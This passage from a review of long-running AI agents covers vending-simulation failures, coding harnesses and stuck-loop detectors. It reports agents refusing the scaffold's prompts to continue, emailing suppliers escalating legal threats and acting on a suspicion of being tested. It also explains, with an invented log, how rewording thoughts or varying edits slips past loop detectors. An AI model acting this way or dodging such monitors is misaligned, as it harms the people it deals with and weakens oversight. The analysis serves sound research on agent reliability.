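Loops that begin with a failed call would probably get worse, because the agent could repeat the call more times before it could drop its plan. In small models, each failure also adds another copy of the call to the context, which makes the next repeat more likely. More frequent planning is not enough to break such a loop either, because the model in *Feedback That Backfires* often made the same choice again even though it could choose differently after every failure. The agent needs something that leads it to a different plan,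 such as a description of the failure, a new observation or a stronger model's choice of the next step.

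## Reports from long-running agents in use

Most of the experiments so far lasted a few dozen steps or fewer. Some developers leave agents running for days or weeks, and their reports show what happens to plans over longer periods. These runs are much less controlled than experiments, so it is harder to tell what caused the behavior.

### Two failed vending businesses

Backlund and Petersson (2025) had agents run a simulated vending machine in *Vending-Bench*. Both work at Andon Labs, which built the test. The agent starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, orders stock by email and uses a second program to fill the machine. It chooses an action after every result, usually for up to 2,000 messages. It has access to only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history.

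The shortest of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's five runs began with a sensible plan to order products, wait for them to arrive and stock the machine. But the agent acted as if its orders had already arrived when they hadn't, so its instructions to fill the machine produced errors. It also assumed that the business would fail after ten days without sales, when the rule was ten days in a row without paying the fee.

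The agent then searched for a support team that did not exist, emailed imaginary executives and announced that the business had closed. When the daily fee continued, it reported a cybercrime to the FBI. It refused the scaffold's repeated prompts to continue and never sold anything.

Backlund and Petersson saw several models make the same mistake. When a supplier's email gives a delivery date, the agent tries to stock the machine that morning, although the goods may arrive later in the day. They point out that the agent only had to wait or check again. This may not fully explain the Sonnet run, in which the agent wrote that it had lost $24, equal to 12 daily fees, and had $476 left. If those figures are right, it had not paid for any stock, and its order may never have gone through.

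Sonnet abandoned a workable plan and then stuck to its decision to close. It could have changed course after any message, so planning more often would probably not have helped unless it had also led Sonnet to check the stock again.

In Sonnet's second-shortest run, sales were poor because the agent did not understand how to stock the machine, but it blamed the machine's location. It researched permits for a new site and arranged meetings about other locations. The new subgoal still served the goal of making money, but it was based on a wrong diagnosis, as in the coding runs where agents fixed the wrong problem.

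One agent did recover after looking at the evidence again. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared at message 245 that its business had failed. More than 800 messages later, it noticed that a delivery email was dated after its attempt to stock the machine. It tried again and made some sales.

Lost records don't explain all these failures. On average, Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling 24 days before its memory was full. Sonnet stopped 51 days after its memory was full, so it may have lost something it needed. Across models, Backlund and Petersson found almost no correlation (0.17) between the day the memory filled and the day sales stopped. They also chose the runs they describe in detail because those runs were extreme, so these examples of how an agent can fail can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

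### Newer models

Newer models run the simulated business for a full year in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*. GPT-6 Astra finished with $15,515 on average and Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Sol reached $14,428 and Claude Opus 5.5 reached $9,235. The best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year, whereas in the original test every model, on average, stopped selling before its run ended.

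The two versions are not directly comparable. The second has more difficult suppliers and customers, but it also gives agents clearer scoring rules and better tools for notes and reminders, which may have prevented some failures. Astra's balance was still only roughly a quarter of the $63,000 or so a year that a strong strategy could earn, according to an Andon Labs estimate cited in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

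An agent can score poorly without losing track of its plan. Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth in a vending test, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report based on a post by Andon Labs. The agent suspected that it was being tested and remembered details from the original paper. It treated a supplier's closure as a trap and placed only small orders, which kept it from getting wholesale prices. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces another vending test, says that final results alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail.

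### Keeping finished work between sessions

A coding agent's context can fill up before it finishes a large project. It then continues in a new session with no memory of the last one. In November 2025, Justin Young of Anthropic described the resulting problems in Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*. (A harness is another name for a scaffold.)

When Anthropic asked its agent to build a copy of the claude.ai website, the agent tended to attempt the whole job at once. It often ran out of context halfway through a feature and left no explanation, so in the next session the agent had to guess what had happened and get the basic app working again. Later in a project, an agent starting a new session sometimes saw that several features existed and declared the job finished.

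In the first problem, the agent took on too much and lost the record of its work. In the second, it had no clear statement of what remained. Neither is evidence that the agent replanned too often.

Anthropic's remedy starts with a special first session that prepares three records:

- A feature list breaks the request into small requirements, each with steps for testing it. The list for the claude.ai copy had over 200 entries, all initially marked as failing.
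- A progress file describes what each session did.
- A version history, kept with the program Git, stores the successive states of the code.

Each later session makes a limited amount of progress and updates the records, so the next session can make a new plan without repeating finished work. According to Zapvol's *Long-Running Harness*, a summary of Young's post, the agent can also use the version history to restore the last working code after a bad change. The feature list has to stay intact too. According to a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), the team stored it as structured data (JSON) because its models were less likely to overwrite that than ordinary formatted text.

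A permanent list protects finished work, but it can also preserve an outdated subgoal, such as the web shop's old discount test, so someone still has to check the list against the current request.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also keeps a to-do list outside the model's context, according to *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a summary of the company's advice. Such notes directly help an agent only if it reads them. In Vending-Bench, Sonnet wrote a long summary every day but never retrieved any of them.

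Anthropic developed its remedy in internal experiments with its own product. It observed the failures, but the benefit of each record is harder to establish because Anthropic introduced the records together with instructions to work in smaller steps.

### When a fresh start helps

Cursor, which sells AI coding tools, ran hundreds of agents on the same project (Wilson Lin, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, January 2026). Its first design gave the agents equal status. Each one checked a shared file to see what the others were doing and claimed a task. A lock stopped two agents from claiming the same task, but waiting for the lock reduced the output of 20 agents to that of two or three.

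Cursor replaced the lock with a simpler system, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. They kept working for long periods without making progress. Lin blames the lack of a hierarchy, since no agent took responsibility for the hard problems. Lin does not report how often the agents changed their plans, so this may not have been thrashing. An agent could keep making small changes indefinitely under one unambitious plan.

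Cursor then divided the work between planners, which keep exploring the code and creating tasks, and workers, each of which works on one task until it is done. At the end of a cycle, another agent judges whether to continue, and the next cycle starts fresh. The plan can therefore keep changing without interrupting a worker in the middle of an edit.

Lin credits this design with solving most of the coordination problems, but says the system still needs "periodic fresh starts to combat drift and tunnel vision". An agent with tunnel vision sticks with an approach it should reconsider, so this is evidence that dropping a plan can help. The code from earlier cycles remains, so agents don't have to repeat all the work after a fresh start.

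Lin describes no comparison of the same system with and without fresh starts, so it's unclear how much the fresh starts helped. A fresh start also removes old errors and failed attempts from the context, which may matter more than dropping the plan. Cursor changed its agents' roles, prompts and models as well, and Lin considers the prompts more important than the models or the scaffold. The main demonstration, a web browser with over a million lines of code, shows that the agents kept producing code for about a week, but not how much of their effort was useful.

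A similar method at Anthropic cleared the context but kept the plan. In *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026), Prithvi Rajasekaran explains that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often began finishing its work too early as it approached what it took to be its context limit. Summarizing the earlier text did not fix this, so the scaffold started a new agent with an empty context and gave it a description of the current state and the next steps. Any benefit therefore came from the empty context rather than from a new plan.

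Claude Opus 4.5 mostly no longer ended its work too early, so Rajasekaran removed the resets. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses this case to argue that developers should keep questioning the assumptions behind a scaffold, because a fix for one model may be unnecessary for the next.

Rajasekaran also describes an agent that deliberately dropped its plan. It designed websites, and a second agent tested and scored each version. The first agent then had to choose between refining its design and trying a completely different one. For a Dutch art museum, it had a polished, dark-themed page by the ninth version. On the tenth, it scrapped that page and built a three-dimensional gallery that visitors could walk through. Rajasekaran admired the change as a creative leap.

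Someone reading the log might have said that the agent abandoned a valid plan here. But the museum site was picked as a highlight, and Rajasekaran says he regularly preferred a middle version to the last one. Changing direction is less risky when the scaffold saves every version, because a person can go back to the best one.

### What stuck-agent detectors miss

Many scaffolds watch for agents that have stopped making progress. OpenHands, an open-source system for coding agents, turns its detector on by default. The documentation from OpenHands lists five patterns, counted since the last message from the user:

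- The same action produces the same result four or more times.
- The same action produces an error three or more times.
- The agent sends three or more messages in a row without user input or meaningful progress.
- Two different pairs of action and result alternate for six or more cycles.
- Errors caused by an overfull context keep recurring.

The detector can then stop the agent. Two actions match only if they have the same tool, the same content and the same thought. An agent could therefore escape detection by wording its plans differently:

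```
INVENTED LOG: the same oscillation in different words
51  THOUGHT: correct the rounding in discount.py
    edit_file("discount.py")  -> saved
52  THOUGHT: safer to leave that file alone
    undo_edit("discount.py")  -> restored
53  THOUGHT: the discount function should round the price
    edit_file("discount.py")  -> saved
54  THOUGHT: on reflection, keep the original function
    undo_edit("discount.py")  -> restored
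```

Even if every edit is identical, the thoughts differ, so the rule for alternating actions would never apply. Vstorm's *Stuck Loop Detection*, the documentation for another scaffold, describes a rule that compares only the tool and its arguments. It triggers after three identical calls in a row or after two calls alternate twice, so it would detect this loop at step 54. But it would not trigger if an agent made a slightly different edit each time.

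Vending-Bench describes a run in which Claude 3.5 Haiku kept repeating an action in different words. The model checked its stock only once, before its order arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money without sending the goods. It emailed the supplier every day with growing threats, from 30 days' notice of legal action to one second's notice. Because each email had different content, a rule that looks for identical calls would not have counted them as repeats.

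A detector can also reset its count too soon. In its worst Vending-Bench run, o3-mini wrote its tool calls as ordinary text for about 1,300 messages, so none of them ran. After each message, the scaffold sent an automatic reminder to continue, labelled as a message from the user. OpenHands' detector checks only what follows the latest user message, so each reminder would have reset its count in that set-up.

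OpenRouter, a service that connects programs to language models, instead counts each time a model sees a call's result and makes the same call again. Using another tool in between does not reset the count, so the detector can find repeats that are spread out. But like other exact-match rules, it would also count a useful rerun of a test after an edit. Changing the tool's input resets the count, so an agent that alternated between editing two files could avoid detection.

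These detectors compare actions and text but don't check whether the agent had a good reason to change its plan, so they catch simple loops more reliably than needless changes of strategy.

### Few fair comparisons

*The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026* (Zaninotto, 2026) examines 246 code repositories and 57 publications about scaffolds for coding agents. Zaninotto considered about one result properly measured. In that test, the same model with the same tools completed between 68% and 88% of 25 tasks, depending on which of eight scaffolds it used. Luck may account for part of this five-task difference, and the scaffolds also differ in many ways besides how often they replan.

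Rajasekaran compared his full scaffold with a single agent by having each build a program for making video games. The full scaffold produced a game that worked, while the single agent's game did not respond to the controls. But the full scaffold cost over 20 times as much, and with only one run of each, we can't tell whether planning, testing or more computation made the difference.

Models are even harder to compare when they run real businesses. Petersson (2026), in a talk also titled *Vending-Bench*, describes a café in Stockholm that lost about $6,000 before fixed costs while Gemini 3.1 Pro managed it. Results improved modestly after GPT-5.5 took over, but the two models faced different conditions because Gemini had managed the opening, when newspaper coverage brought unusual demand.

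Andon Labs is turning records from its real businesses into repeatable simulations. It replayed one song request to an AI radio presenter 25 times with each of four models and counted how often each model played the song. A developer could study an abandoned plan the same way, by restarting the agent many times from just before it changed course and varying only whether the scaffold asked for a new plan.
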